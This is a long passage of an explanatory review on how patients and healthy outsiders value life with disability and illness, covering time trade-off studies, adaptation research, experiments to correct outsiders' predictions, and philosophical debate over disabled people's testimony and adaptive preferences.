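Henry and colleagues knew of only two published studies, including this one, that had sampled dialysis patients' daily lives in this way. The best check on insiders' memories therefore comes from 49 people around Ann Arbor, Michigan, who had all been on dialysis for at least three months.

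### Current and former colostomy patients

Someone who has lived both with and without a condition should be the best judge of the difference. Surgeons can reverse some colostomies, so researchers can ask the same questions of people who still have one and people who used to. *Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 195 patients by mail, 100 of whom had regained normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public online.

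The survey included a time trade-off in which people had 10 years, or 120 months, left to live with a colostomy. According to the 2005 review, current patients would give up 12 of those months on average to live without one, and former patients more than three times as many. The values are:

current patients: (120 − 12) ÷ 120 = 0.90

former patients: less than (120 − 36) ÷ 120 = 0.70

Loewenstein and Ubel give the current patients' median as 18 months, which makes their value 0.85. The difference between an average and a median doesn't easily explain this discrepancy, because a few people willing to give up many months would normally pull the average above the median. With either figure, current patients valued life with a colostomy much more highly than former patients did. Former patients, despite having lived with a colostomy, valued it about as the public did.

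The philosopher Nir Eyal sides with former patients in *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients*. He asks why people who have just been cured of a condition think life with it was so bad, if it is really so good. Both groups have experienced both states, but former patients have experienced good health more recently, and current patients may no longer appreciate what they are missing.

Eyal proposes to correct current patients' values by the ratio between the two groups' values. For colostomies, if we take 0.70 as the former patients' value, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.29. If people with a similar but incurable condition valued it at 0.80, dividing by 1.29 would lower that value to 0.62. For a person with ten years to live, this would raise the time they would give up to be cured from two years to nearly four.

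Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, replies that former patients have biases of their own. Their relief at being rid of the condition may make them forget how well they had adapted to it. They also chose the treatment, and people like to think that their important decisions were good. Menzel sees no reason to assume that their judgment after recovery is better than the one they made while they had the condition. He also objects to using recovered patients' judgments to correct the values of people with incurable conditions, since no one has recovered from those conditions.

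There is some evidence that patients remember bad periods as worse than they were. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2011) asked people to rate their well-being within a week of leaving the hospital with a new colostomy, and again a month later. Their scores rose by about 4 points, but when asked at one month how much they had improved, they recalled a rise of about 9. They must have remembered their first week as worse than they had rated it at the time. Smith and colleagues suspected something similar in former patients, who may have inferred how a colostomy must have affected their lives instead of remembering how it did.

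The two groups may also have had different experiences. Doctors intend some colostomies to be temporary, and a person who expects to be rid of hers in six months has little reason to get used to it. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after surgery and found that life satisfaction rose among those with permanent colostomies but not among those with reversible ones. Many former patients may therefore have accurately reported an unhappy period, even though current patients accurately reported a better one. However, Peeters and colleagues, who probably studied many of the same people, found no significant difference between the permanent and temporary groups.

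In an older study, Boyd and colleagues (1990) described life with a colostomy to five groups and asked them to value it. Two of the groups had been treated for rectal cancer, one with surgery that left them with colostomies and the other with radiotherapy that did not. The colostomy patients valued life with a colostomy more highly than the radiotherapy patients did, so having had the same cancer was not enough to produce the insiders' view. The doctors who specialized in the disease also gave high values, perhaps because seeing many colostomy patients over many years had taught them something that the emergency staff in the spinal injury survey had no chance to learn.

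Current patients are the better guide to how life with a colostomy feels, because they only have to report their present experience. In a time trade-off, they must also judge how many years of life they would give up for better health. Loewenstein and Ubel cite research in which many dialysis patients would give up over half of their remaining years for working kidneys, which implies a value below 0.5 for life on dialysis, even though such patients report fairly normal moods.

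When people without a condition give it a low value, they may be expressing fear rather than predicting unhappiness. In a lecture for the Office of Health Economics, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) argued that when members of the public compare blindness with perfect health in a time trade-off, their answers measure fear. Former colostomy patients might well fear having a colostomy again, which would help explain why they answer like the public even if they have forgotten nothing about living with one.

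### Following people through the onset of disability

None of these studies compares people with themselves before they became ill or disabled. Neither does the most famous study of adaptation, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The accident victims thus rated themselves less happy than the winners did, although people often quote the study as showing that the two groups end up equally happy.

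The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, and the accident victims were clearly less happy than both. The victims' average was still above the middle of the scale, which surprised the researchers. Researchers who know the study well summarize it in different ways. Riis and colleagues describe people with paraplegia as "not that much less happy than lottery winners", which understates a difference of a full point out of five. Lacey and colleagues say that the victims adapted to a large extent but did not fully recover. Brickman and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so the claim that the victims adapted is an inference.

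Panel studies are better suited to the question, because they put the same questions to the same people every year. Some of those people become disabled along the way, and researchers can compare their answers before and after. Lucas (2007) did this with two national panels, one German and one British. When people became disabled, their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the panel and the severity of the disability, and it recovered little in the years that followed. (The standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary. A fall of one standard deviation would take a person from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom sixth.)

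In *Does happiness adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2008) estimated more recovery than Lucas did. They estimated that people eventually regain about 30% of the life satisfaction they initially lose to a severe disability, and about 50% if the disability is moderate. Both studies used the same British panel, so part of the disagreement must come from how they analyzed it. Neither result supports the idea that people usually return to their original level of satisfaction.

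Scale recalibration would not support that idea. If people lower their standards after becoming disabled, their ratings will recover more than their lives do, and the lasting loss will be larger than the panel studies show.

However, people may be adapting even if their ratings stay flat after the onset of disability. These surveys define disability broadly, and many of the conditions they include get worse over time. A man whose arthritis is more painful every winter may be getting better at living with it and still give the same rating each year.

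Recent Australian research shows that quality of life follows varied paths among people with disabilities. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* used up to ten years of data from a national panel on 3,724 people who had reported a disability in 2011, and grouped them by how their quality of life changed over time. It stayed high for 33% of them, stayed low for 36.5%, improved from a moderate level for 18.9%, and declined for 11.6%. People with psychosocial disabilities were especially likely to be in the low group.

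These paths are weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem. Everyone in the study was already disabled at the start, so it has no record of their lives before disability. Many also recovered. Among people who reported a single type of disability in one year, a quarter reported none the next, and disability became less common over time in the group whose scores improved. That group may have become healthier without adapting. The score covers areas such as physical functioning, pain and mental health and, like an EQ-5D score, weights them by the public's preferences. A contented person who cannot climb stairs therefore loses points, partly because outsiders think climbing stairs matters.

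If most people kept adapting for many years, those who had been disabled for longer should be doing better, but two of the studies that checked found little sign of this. Riis and colleagues found that years on dialysis did not predict patients' moods. Jamoom, Horner-Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Age at disability onset and self-reported health status*, analyzed a telephone survey of 11,905 disabled American adults and found that, after adjusting for age, years since onset were unrelated to whether people rated their health as fair or poor. Perhaps most adaptation happens in the first months. But both studies compared different people at one point in time, and ratings of health are a poor measure of contentment.

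Although outsiders underestimate how well people adapt, recent patients in two groups overestimated how much better they would feel. Peeters and colleagues also surveyed people who had lost a limb about six weeks earlier, on average. Their well-being score averaged 56.2, and they predicted that it would be 63.4 three months later, but it was 56.1. New colostomy patients expected to gain about 10 points in their first month and gained about 4. The amputees may already have done much of their adapting before the first survey, and only 32 of them supplied the figures for well-being. Still, a recent amputee's report of how life is now deserves more trust than her prediction of how it will be a few months later.

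Money may affect how quickly people adapt to disability. Lacey and colleagues cite earlier research by members of their own team in which people with little money adapted more gradually. This fits Koch's point that how well a disabled person lives depends on much more than the diagnosis.

### How much of the gap is outsider error

The study by Lacey and colleagues allows a rough estimate, because people rated their own lives, lung disease and diabetes on the same scale. In the table, "healthy" means having neither disease. The last row subtracts 8 points because older people's health ratings were that much higher when the standard was left unstated.

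| | Lung disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people's rating of their own lives | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Patients' rating of their own lives | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Healthy people's rating of life with the described illness | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| Difference between healthy people's and patients' lives | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| Difference that healthy people imagined | 28.3 | 19.1 |
| Gap between patients' ratings and healthy people's estimates | 18.6 | 14.9 |
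| Gap that remains if patients' ratings are 8 points too high | 10.6 | 6.9 |

Healthy people were right that illness lowers quality of life, but they imagined about three times the actual difference for lung disease and more than four times for diabetes. If we accept the patients' ratings, the whole gap between those ratings and healthy people's estimates is outsider error. If we assume that the patients inflated their ratings by 8 points, 57% of the gap remains for lung disease and 46% for diabetes, so the ideal correction share would be about 0.57 or 0.46 instead of 1. That assumption is harsh, since the 8-point figure comes from a different question and Lacey and colleagues found no sign that patients used the scale more generously. In the dialysis study, where the patients' summaries closely matched their recorded moods, nearly all of the gap remains.

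So outsider error probably accounts for at least half of the gap for these three illnesses, and perhaps almost all of it. But lung disease patients themselves rated the illness, as described to them, far below their own lives, so much of the error there may come from judging a life by a short description of an illness. The estimate does not extend to severe disabilities such as quadriplegia, because none of these studies included a comparable test of recalibration for them.

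For pain, the usual gap between patients and outsiders is reversed. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) suspected that people underestimate the burden of conditions with no outward sign. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, they found that patients in pain valued life with pain lower than people without pain did. This is hard to explain if patients exaggerate how well they live, since people with chronic pain have as much reason as anyone to keep up appearances. It also supports the suspicion that outsiders, who overrate life with pain, find pain harder to imagine than using a wheelchair.

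## Experiments that try to correct outsiders' predictions

How to correct outsiders' predictions depends on why they are wrong. A woman who imagines being paralyzed and thinks only of the wheelchair needs to be reminded of what else would fill her day. If she instead expects the despair of the first week to last thirty years, she needs to know what the second year is like.

### The focusing illusion and neglect of adaptation

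The best-known evidence for the focusing illusion comes from a study of where people live, not of illness. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in California and two in the Midwest. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives from −5 to 5. Others rated the life of a student at another of the universities who shared their values and interests. After adjustment for demographic differences, Californians' and Midwesterners' satisfaction with life differed by only 0.01 points. But students in the Midwest expected Californians to be more satisfied by 0.57 points, and students in California expected a difference of 0.64 in the same direction.

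The students were right that Californians were happier with the weather, and the actual difference for winters alone was 4 points. But they overestimated how much the weather matters in the life of someone who mostly thinks about exams, friends and money. Adaptation does not easily explain this result, because the Midwesterners had not come to like their winters.

Students also rated other people's lives lower than their own when nobody had mentioned illness. They gave their own lives an average of 2.79 and the life of a similar student elsewhere 1.99. So when researchers ask outsiders how satisfied disabled people are, part of the outsiders' pessimism may have nothing to do with disability. The dialysis study avoided this problem by asking healthy people to imagine being on dialysis themselves.

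According to Wilson and Gilbert (2005), people who experience an important event they don't understand well first attend to it, then react, then explain it to themselves and finally adapt. When they predict their feelings, they neglect adaptation because they don't realize how readily they will make sense of the event. They therefore expect their first reaction to last.

The two causes overlap. Schkade and Kahneman think people adapt to paralysis partly because their attention moves on to things like food and gossip. So an outsider who can't stop thinking about the wheelchair also misses one of the ways people adapt.

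### Imagining the rest of the day

If narrow attention is the problem, widening it should help. Wilson and Gilbert report that football fans make more moderate predictions about how a win or loss will affect their happiness after thinking carefully about the other events that will demand their attention.

*Disability and sunshine* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2005) tried this approach with paraplegia and amputation. *Sawang-sinawang* (Hikmiah and Rahajeng, 2020) adapted three of the exercises for students in Indonesia and describes how they work. In one, people rate how much better or worse eight ordinary events, such as seeing friends, paying bills and getting stuck in traffic, would be with the disability. In another, they do the same for the five activities that took up most of their time the day before. In the third, they list three parts of life that would get worse, three that would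 stay the same and three that would get better.

The exercises did not work as the researchers had hoped. According to Hikmiah and Rahajeng, the original experiment found no statistically significant effect.

The focusing illusion may still play a part. A football result has no effect on a fan's Tuesday meeting, so thinking about the meeting puts the result in proportion. But paraplegia affects travel, exercise and getting to the meeting, so a person who goes through her day item by item may discover losses she had not considered. The exercises also asked about the disability at every step, which may have kept people's attention on it when the aim was to put it in perspective.

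In the Indonesian study, 196 students imagined an accident that left them permanently disabled and rated their quality of life from 0 to 100. The average was 39.6 after the exercise about yesterday's activities, 45.0 after the one about ordinary events and 49.9 after the lists of changes. Hikmiah and Rahajeng conclude that all three exercises reduced the focusing illusion, but every student did one of them, so there are no predictions made without an exercise for comparison. The lists may have had the highest average because they required students to name three improvements. The study also has no ratings from disabled people, so the correction share cannot be calculated.

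### Remembering one's own recoveries

Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson had more success with an exercise about adaptation. They asked people to recall an upsetting event from their past and consider how their feelings about it had changed. People who did this rated life with paraplegia modestly higher.

Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tested a similar exercise on 359 people and measured its effect with the person trade-off. This method asks how many people with a condition a program would have to save to be as worthwhile as one that saves a given number of healthy people. If someone judges saving 125 people with paraplegia to be as good as saving 100 healthy people, their answer gives life with paraplegia a value of 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8. The exercise raised the value participants placed on saving people who already had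 paraplegia and people who would newly acquire it. But answers to such questions also reflect ideas about fairness. Someone who thinks life with paraplegia is miserable may still believe that every life counts equally, so the higher values don't necessarily mean that participants predicted a happier life with paraplegia.

The effect disappeared when the same researchers asked people what they would give up to avoid a condition themselves. *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (Damschroder et al., 2008) reports a trial with 1,117 Americans. Some answered a time trade-off and others a standard gamble, in which people state what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health. Half did the adaptation exercise first, and it made no significant difference to their values. A correction share would therefore be close to 0, as long as patients valued the conditions differently.

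The researchers suggest that the exercise changed how people thought a chronic illness would feel but not how much they would trade to avoid it. That is possible, but the trial can't confirm it. According to an earlier conference summary of the trial (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005), people answered questions during the exercise about how upsetting a condition would become. Those who expected it to become more upsetting gave it lower values. Without the same answers from people who didn't do the exercise, we don't know whether it changed anyone's expectations.

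One of the four conditions was severe pain, which participants valued at 0.79 on average, higher than paraplegia at 0.73. People in pain tend to value life with pain lower than outsiders do, so an exercise that raised all four values would probably have made the error about pain worse. A general reminder that people adapt doesn't identify which conditions are hard to adapt to. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022) cites a study in which people expected adapting to depression to be easier than adapting to paraplegia, when the reverse seems to be true.

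It would be a mistake to persuade people that they would adapt completely, even to physical disability, because Oswald and Powdthavee found only partial recovery.

### Trying out blindness

Another approach is to have people experience a simulated disability instead of imagining it, for instance by having sighted people wear blindfolds. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) found that this can backfire. After briefly simulating blindness, people judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than other participants did. They also expected to adapt more slowly if they became blind themselves.

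A blindfold simulates the first few minutes of blindness, before people have learned any of the skills that blind people use. They bump into a table and can't find the door. Someone who has been blind for ten years knows where the table is, may use a cane, and probably isn't thinking about being blind. Coleman points out that people who try to imagine being blind tend to imagine becoming blind instead. Wearing a blindfold makes this mistake more vivid, and people may trust their impression more because they felt it themselves.

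Silverman and colleagues measured beliefs about ability, so their results don't give a correction share for quality of life. A person could underestimate blind people's abilities and still predict their happiness accurately. But if people expect to adapt slowly to blindness, their predictions of happiness are likely to be less accurate too.

### Relying on another person's report

Outsiders can rely on testimony instead of imagining an experience themselves. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) tested how well this works with 25 undergraduate women about to go on a five-minute speed date. According to Time magazine, some of them saw a photograph of the man and a profile with details such as his height and favorite movie. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him.

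The women who saw only the number predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would react to an evaluation by a peer, and another student's reaction was again a better guide than information about the event. Both the participants and independent judges believed the opposite. A correction share would not fit these results, because the researchers compared each person's prediction with that person's own later reaction rather than with an average for insiders.

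In a passage that Bownds (2009) quotes on a blog, Gilbert and colleagues explain that relying on someone else's report works better than imagination when people differ little from one another and imagination is badly wrong. It works worse when people differ a lot and imagination is fairly accurate.

Some figures from Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, show how this could apply to illness. Coleman reports that people with chronic conditions such as diabetes, asthma and epilepsy rated their happiness at 5.9 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, while healthy people expected them to say 3.9. The outsiders' guess was thus 2 points too low. Suppose that individual patients' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is an invented figure. A man who has just learned that he has diabetes wants to predict his own rating a few years from now. The typical size of his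 error (the square root of the average squared error) depends on what he relies on:

outsiders' guess: √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points

one randomly chosen patient's report: √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points

the average of ten patients' reports: √(1.5² + 1.5² ÷ 10) ≈ 1.6 points

The calculation assumes that he will be an ordinary member of the group and that the reports are accurate. Under those assumptions, even one patient's report is a better prediction than the outsiders' guess if the standard deviation is smaller than the outsiders' error of 2 points.

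But people with the same condition can differ much more than this. The locked-in patients, for example, included a mostly contented group and a very unhappy one. One patient's report would be a poor guide to another's feelings, and a person who heard from a single cheerful patient could be as wrong as someone who had heard from nobody. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) also notes that Gilbert's method works badly when people's emotional responses vary widely.

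Walsh and Ayton objected instead that Gilbert and colleagues had forced people to use the reports by withholding all information about the event. In ordinary life, a person who hears that dialysis patients are usually in good spirits also knows about the needles and the hours in the chair. She can draw on her own picture of dialysis instead of the report, while participants in the speed-dating experiment had only the report to go on.

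### Hearing from people with arthritis

In *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, McTaggart-Cowan, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2010) interviewed 200 people in two South Yorkshire towns and gave them both a description of an illness and testimony about it. Half began by valuing mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis in a time trade-off with 25 years to live. The interviewers did not name the disease. The severe description included extreme pain, much difficulty lifting a full cup and being unable to climb five steps.

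Participants then listened to recordings of three patients and discussed them with the interviewer. The first patient was still struggling. She had hidden how bad things were from her family and once needed about five minutes to get out of a chair. The second had taken up swimming, went five mornings a week and felt better than she had a few years earlier. The third had tried being angry about her arthritis but found it better to live with it than to fight it. After the discussion, participants valued the three descriptions again. The table compares their answers with values from an earlier study of patients.

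| Severity | Public, before recordings | Public, after recordings | Patients | Correction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 | None, as there was no gap |
| Moderate | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

For severe arthritis, the recordings closed about two-fifths of the gap, since (0.42 − 0.25) ÷ (0.66 − 0.25) = 0.41. The share for moderate arthritis is higher, but it is less reliable because the gap was only 0.09.

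The mild description is a useful control because the public already agreed with patients about it. The recordings still raised its value by 0.06, the same amount as for moderate arthritis. That looks like general optimism, which moved people closer to patients on moderate arthritis but further from them on the mild description. But the value of severe arthritis, where the public had been most mistaken, rose by 0.17, nearly three times as much. This suggests that optimism isn't the whole explanation, although an answer of 0.25 also has more room to rise than one of 0.81.

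Some of the increase may have come from naming the disease, since participants first learned from the recordings that the descriptions were of arthritis. In *Construction of TTO utilities*, 84 people valued six descriptions of rheumatoid arthritis. Those who saw the name of the disease gave higher values, perhaps because a familiar name makes the symptoms seem less frightening.

The patients' values are also uncertain because they came from different people in a different study. Small changes in interview method can shift time trade-off values by 0.10 or more, so the figure of 0.66 might have been 0.56 or 0.76 if both studies had used the same method. The share for severe arthritis would then be 0.55 or 0.33. The participants weren't all outsiders either. In the group that valued the descriptions before hearing the recordings, 26 of the 100 had some form of arthritis, and people with arthritis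 tended to raise their values less than people with no experience of illness.

The other half of the sample heard the recordings before valuing anything. Their average for severe arthritis was 0.36, compared with the first group's original 0.25. That makes the share of the gap closed only 0.27, and the published averages and standard deviations suggest that a difference of this size between the groups could be due to chance. The interviewers then showed these participants the patients' values next to their own. When the participants answered again, their average rose to 0.42, which closed a fifth of the remaining gap of 0.30.

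The listeners may have been right to hold back. A woman who swims 64 lengths in an hour lives a very different life from someone who cannot climb five steps. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that the patients' condition did not match the descriptions and that the recordings may have been too positive, because they came from a website meant to support patients. A listener could believe the recordings and still reasonably doubt that they applied to severe arthritis. This mismatch is a weaker reason to discount the patients' values, which were for states similar to the ones described.

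### Not heard, not believed or not used

Testimony can fail to correct an outsider because she never hears it, doesn't believe it, or believes it but leaves it out of her judgment. Each failure calls for a different remedy, but we can't tell from a correction share of 0.41 which one is responsible.

Many outsiders have probably never heard from an insider. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often people with paraplegia are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia estimated that they are in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32% of the time. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% bad and 53% good. The difference may arise because contact corrects people's estimates, or because cheerful people with paraplegia have more friends. Nobody asked people with paraplegia the same questions, so we can't calculate a correction share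 from the students' estimates.

Knowing someone may not be enough, however. Pollmann and Finkenauer found in *Empathic forecasting* that people overestimate how strongly an emotional event will affect both friends and strangers. Friends don't necessarily talk about how an ordinary week feels. If people think imagining an event is more reliable than asking someone who has been through it, as Gilbert's participants did, they have little reason to ask.

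A second possibility is that outsiders don't believe the testimony. The leader who told Ubel that his research showed that patients were in deep denial had heard the testimony and dismissed it. The arthritis recordings may even have encouraged such doubts. The first patient said she put on a front so that nobody would know how bad she felt, and someone who had just heard that might wonder what the cheerful swimmer was leaving out.

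Listeners can also believe what patients say about themselves but doubt that they would manage as well in the patients' place. McTaggart-Cowan, O'Cathain and colleagues interviewed 12 people in depth for *A qualitative study exploring the general population's perception of rheumatoid arthritis* (2009), using the same kind of recordings. One young man accepted that he would have to change his life if he had arthritis but found the changes very hard to imagine. Many of those with no experience of arthritis said they would not raise their values all the way to the patients', because they still did not properly understand the disease. But a woman in her forties felt she had been too gloomy when she saw the patients' values, and asked herself whether she was really prepared to give up so much life to avoid discomfort.

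A healthy man in his thirties gave an answer that fits the third failure. After seeing the patients' scores, he thought he would keep his own because he did not have to cope with the condition, though he didn't say the patients were wrong. He seems to have taken the question to be about his own preferences as a healthy person, and the patients' experience did not determine those preferences.

Twelve interviews can't show how common this is. *Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013), a larger experiment, asked 645 people in Britain to choose between five years with a health problem and three years in full health. Some versions of the description stated how satisfied they would be with their lives, so participants didn't have to rely on anyone's testimony. When told that they would be unable to walk but highly satisfied, 53.1% still chose the three healthy years. That choice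 implies that they valued a year of that life at less than 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 of a year in full health.

After adjustment for differences between respondents, the share who chose the shorter, healthy life was about 14 percentage points lower when the description included information about satisfaction than when it didn't. But roughly half the respondents chose to give up two of five years of life to avoid the condition. Some may not have believed that anyone could be satisfied without being able to walk. Others may have believed it but cared about something besides satisfaction, so choosing the shorter life doesn't necessarily mean that a person predicted anything wrongly.

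Dolan and colleagues also tried telling people that they had "learnt to live" with the problem. This reduced the share who chose the healthy years by about 32 percentage points for extreme pain, but by only about 10 points for being unable to walk, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people already expect to come to terms with being unable to walk but don't expect this with pain. The evidence for the first claim is weak, because the estimate for walking was too imprecise to rule out a reduction of 20 points. The second claim is more convincing. Adding that they would be dissatisfied with their health made no significant difference to people's choices about extreme pain, apparently because they had already assumed it.

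## Philosophical arguments about how much insider testimony settles

In the British experiment, people were told they would be unable to walk but highly satisfied with their lives, and about half still chose a shorter life in full health. That choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may care about things that a satisfaction rating doesn't measure.

Three questions are easy to confuse here. How good is a disabled person's life? Is it worse than it would have been without the disability? And is it reasonable to want the disability gone? Suppose a woman with paraplegia rates her life at 8 out of 10 and the rating is accurate. The effect of the paraplegia is:

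effect = her life as it is − her life as it would have been

Her rating of 8 shows how good her life is, but not whether the injury made it better or worse. She is one point worse off if she would otherwise have been at 9, and two points better off if she would have been at 6. The rating also doesn't settle whether she should accept an operation that might let her walk. That depends on the risks, on how much of her life she would have to rebuild, and on what she values apart from her own well-being.

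Campbell and Stramondo (2017), in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being*, examine four interpretations of the common belief that disability is typically bad for disabled people, and argue that all four are false. One interpretation is that disability is bad in itself. In a shorter article, *Disability and Well-Being: Appreciating the Complications* (2016), they point out that the leading theories of well-being don't count disability as bad in itself. A hedonist, for instance, thinks that only unpleasant experiences are bad in themselves, so paralysis can be bad only because of the experiences it causes or prevents. Campbell and Stramondo allow that some disabilities, such as major depression, may be exceptions.

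Most people who fear disability are probably comparing life with a disability to the life they would otherwise have had. Campbell and Stramondo object that disability affects too much of a life for any simple rule about this comparison to hold. If a builder breaks his neck at 19, goes to college because he can no longer work on building sites, and meets his wife there, nobody can observe the life he would have had if he had stayed a builder.

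This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know how one person's life would have gone. It is a weaker reason to doubt averages, and the panel studies found that average life satisfaction falls when people become disabled and recovers only partly. Crawley (2022), in *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, argues that the best version of the common belief is that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one.

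Even a lower average level of well-being among disabled people doesn't quite establish that disability usually causes large harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two life-saving operations. One moderately restricts how far every patient can move their limbs. The other leaves 98% of patients no worse off, or slightly better off, and the remaining 2% paralyzed and in severe pain. The average harm could be the same, although the second operation harms almost nobody. According to the entry, many critics of the common belief would accept Crawley's version of it, as long as it doesn't imply that the harm is usually large.

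### The case for deference

Elizabeth Barnes is the best-known defender of the view that disability is a mere difference. *Is It Bad to Be Disabled?* (Andrić and Wündisch, 2015) summarizes this as the view that disability does not by itself make people worse off on balance. Barnes grants that disabled people may have worse lives in a society that puts barriers in their way. *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025) contrasts her with Peter Singer, who has held that disabled people's lives are typically worse.

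In *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, Barnes (2009) accepts that disability makes life harder, but she distinguishes how well parts of a life go from how well it goes overall. A disability can make some parts worse and others better, and the gains can outweigh the losses. She compares disability to being gay, which also makes life harder in some ways, though few people would now infer that gay people have worse lives.

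Her evidence is what disabled people say. Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was slowly going blind, was inclined to refuse a possible cure, and wrote that what you lose in one place you gain elsewhere. Harriet McBryde Johnson, a disability rights lawyer, described the "great sensual pleasure" of zooming through muggy streets in her power chair. Mary Duffy, a performance artist born without arms, said her body felt whole and right for her.

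Barnes thinks disabled people could be deluded about their lives, but that their testimony is still much better evidence than speculation by people who have never been disabled. The surveys of clinicians support her, since the emergency staff greatly overestimated how much a spinal injury would damage their self-esteem.

Ron Amundson and Sara Goering also defend disabled people's testimony. Amundson (2005) named the belief that disability is bad the "Standard View" and described it as a bias in biomedical ethics. Goering (2008) took her title, *"You Say You're Happy, but…"*, from the usual way of dismissing the testimony. The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that a listener who gives someone's word too little weight out of prejudice wrongs that person as a knower, which she calls an epistemic injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a clear case of this injustice to treat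 disabled people's reports about themselves as especially unreliable. Johnson stopped telling strangers that she enjoyed her life, because they thought they could tell how it was going by looking at her.

The charge is convincing when a person is talking about something she is well placed to know, such as whether she enjoys her life. But Johnson also wrote that the presence or absence of disability doesn't predict quality of life. This claim covers millions of other people, and most studies find a somewhat lower average quality of life among disabled people. Checking her claim against those studies does her no injustice. Similarly, Atkinson could compare blindness with years of sight, while Duffy had never had arms and could only say how life was without them.

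If we defer to disabled people about their own lives, we must also believe those who say that disability has ruined theirs, and Barnes acknowledges that such people exist. Believing everyone leads to the conclusion that the effects of disability vary enormously. Barnes would call disability neutral for that reason, since having one doesn't determine whether a person is better or worse off. But by that standard losing a job is neutral too, because some people are glad of it years later, yet it is still sensible to expect job loss to be bad for most people.

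She also replies that a lower average may reflect stigma and discrimination rather than disability itself. Stigma and discrimination surely explain part of the difference, but Avram Hiller, who reviewed the studies in 2023, argued that they do not explain all of it. The exact share they explain is hard to know even in principle, because philosophers disagree about what a society without discrimination against disabled people would look like.

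### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they must be sour. Jon Elster used the fable to introduce the idea of an adaptive preference, a preference or satisfaction formed by adjusting to limited options. Elster was troubled that the fox changed his mind without thinking, because the grapes were out of reach.

Martha Nussbaum is more concerned with the situation people end up in. She describes women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus service and did not think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. Some philosophers suspect that contented disabled people have lowered their expectations in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Amartya Sen among those who raise a different objection. They accept that disabled people may report a quality of life close to other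 people's, but conclude that satisfaction must be the wrong measure of how well a life is going.

Barnes replies that the argument from adaptive preferences is circular. A preference counts as adaptive in the troubling sense only if the person has adjusted to something bad. So we need to know that blindness is bad before we can discount what blind people say about it, and some of them deny that it is.

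The reply succeeds only when the sole evidence that disability is bad is that it seems so to outsiders. But disabled people have supplied independent evidence. In the panel studies, people rated their lives lower after becoming disabled than before. We can accept those ratings without assuming that disability is bad. However, they are evidence about the average effect and don't show that any particular contented person is mistaken.

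Barnes's reply also doesn't address Elster's version, which doesn't depend on whether the grapes are any good. We can test that version by putting the grapes within the fox's reach. If he still doesn't want them, he wasn't rejecting them simply because he couldn't reach them. Atkinson was in roughly this position when she considered a cure and was inclined to refuse it. Many dialysis patients, by contrast, would give up over half their remaining years for working kidneys. They are in fairly good spirits but still value healthy kidneys, so the fable doesn't describe them either.

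A rarer case also tests the circularity charge. *Toward a Critical Theory of Harm* (Reynolds, 2016) discusses people who can walk, see or hear and want to become disabled, a condition known as body integrity identity disorder. Chloe Jennings-White has wanted to be paraplegic since early childhood and has used a wheelchair for years because it feels right to her. When she appeared on Anderson Cooper's television show, he called her wish "completely inappropriate" because other people have no choice about paraplegia, and the audience applauded. She can walk, so her wish cannot have come from resigning herself to paralysis. If people dismiss it anyway, the main reason may be their belief that paraplegia is bad, as Barnes suspects. They may have other grounds, though, since some neuroscientists think the desire can come from a fault in how the brain represents the body.

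Barnes also argues that the standard examples of adaptive preference involve abuse or oppression, in which one group exploits another, whereas disability is not something that people do to each other. This argument is weaker, because people can also adapt to hardship that nobody inflicted on them. A farmer who has gone hungry through years of drought may stop hoping for more. Disabled people also face discrimination, as Barnes emphasizes, and some of their preferences may be adaptations to it, as when a disabled man stops wanting a job after twenty employers have turned him away.

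Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's own interests from those that are unreliable only as guides to what a just society would do for that person. This man's preference might be of either kind. If he has built a good life around painting and his friends, he may be right that a job would not improve it, but employers should still stop rejecting disabled applicants.

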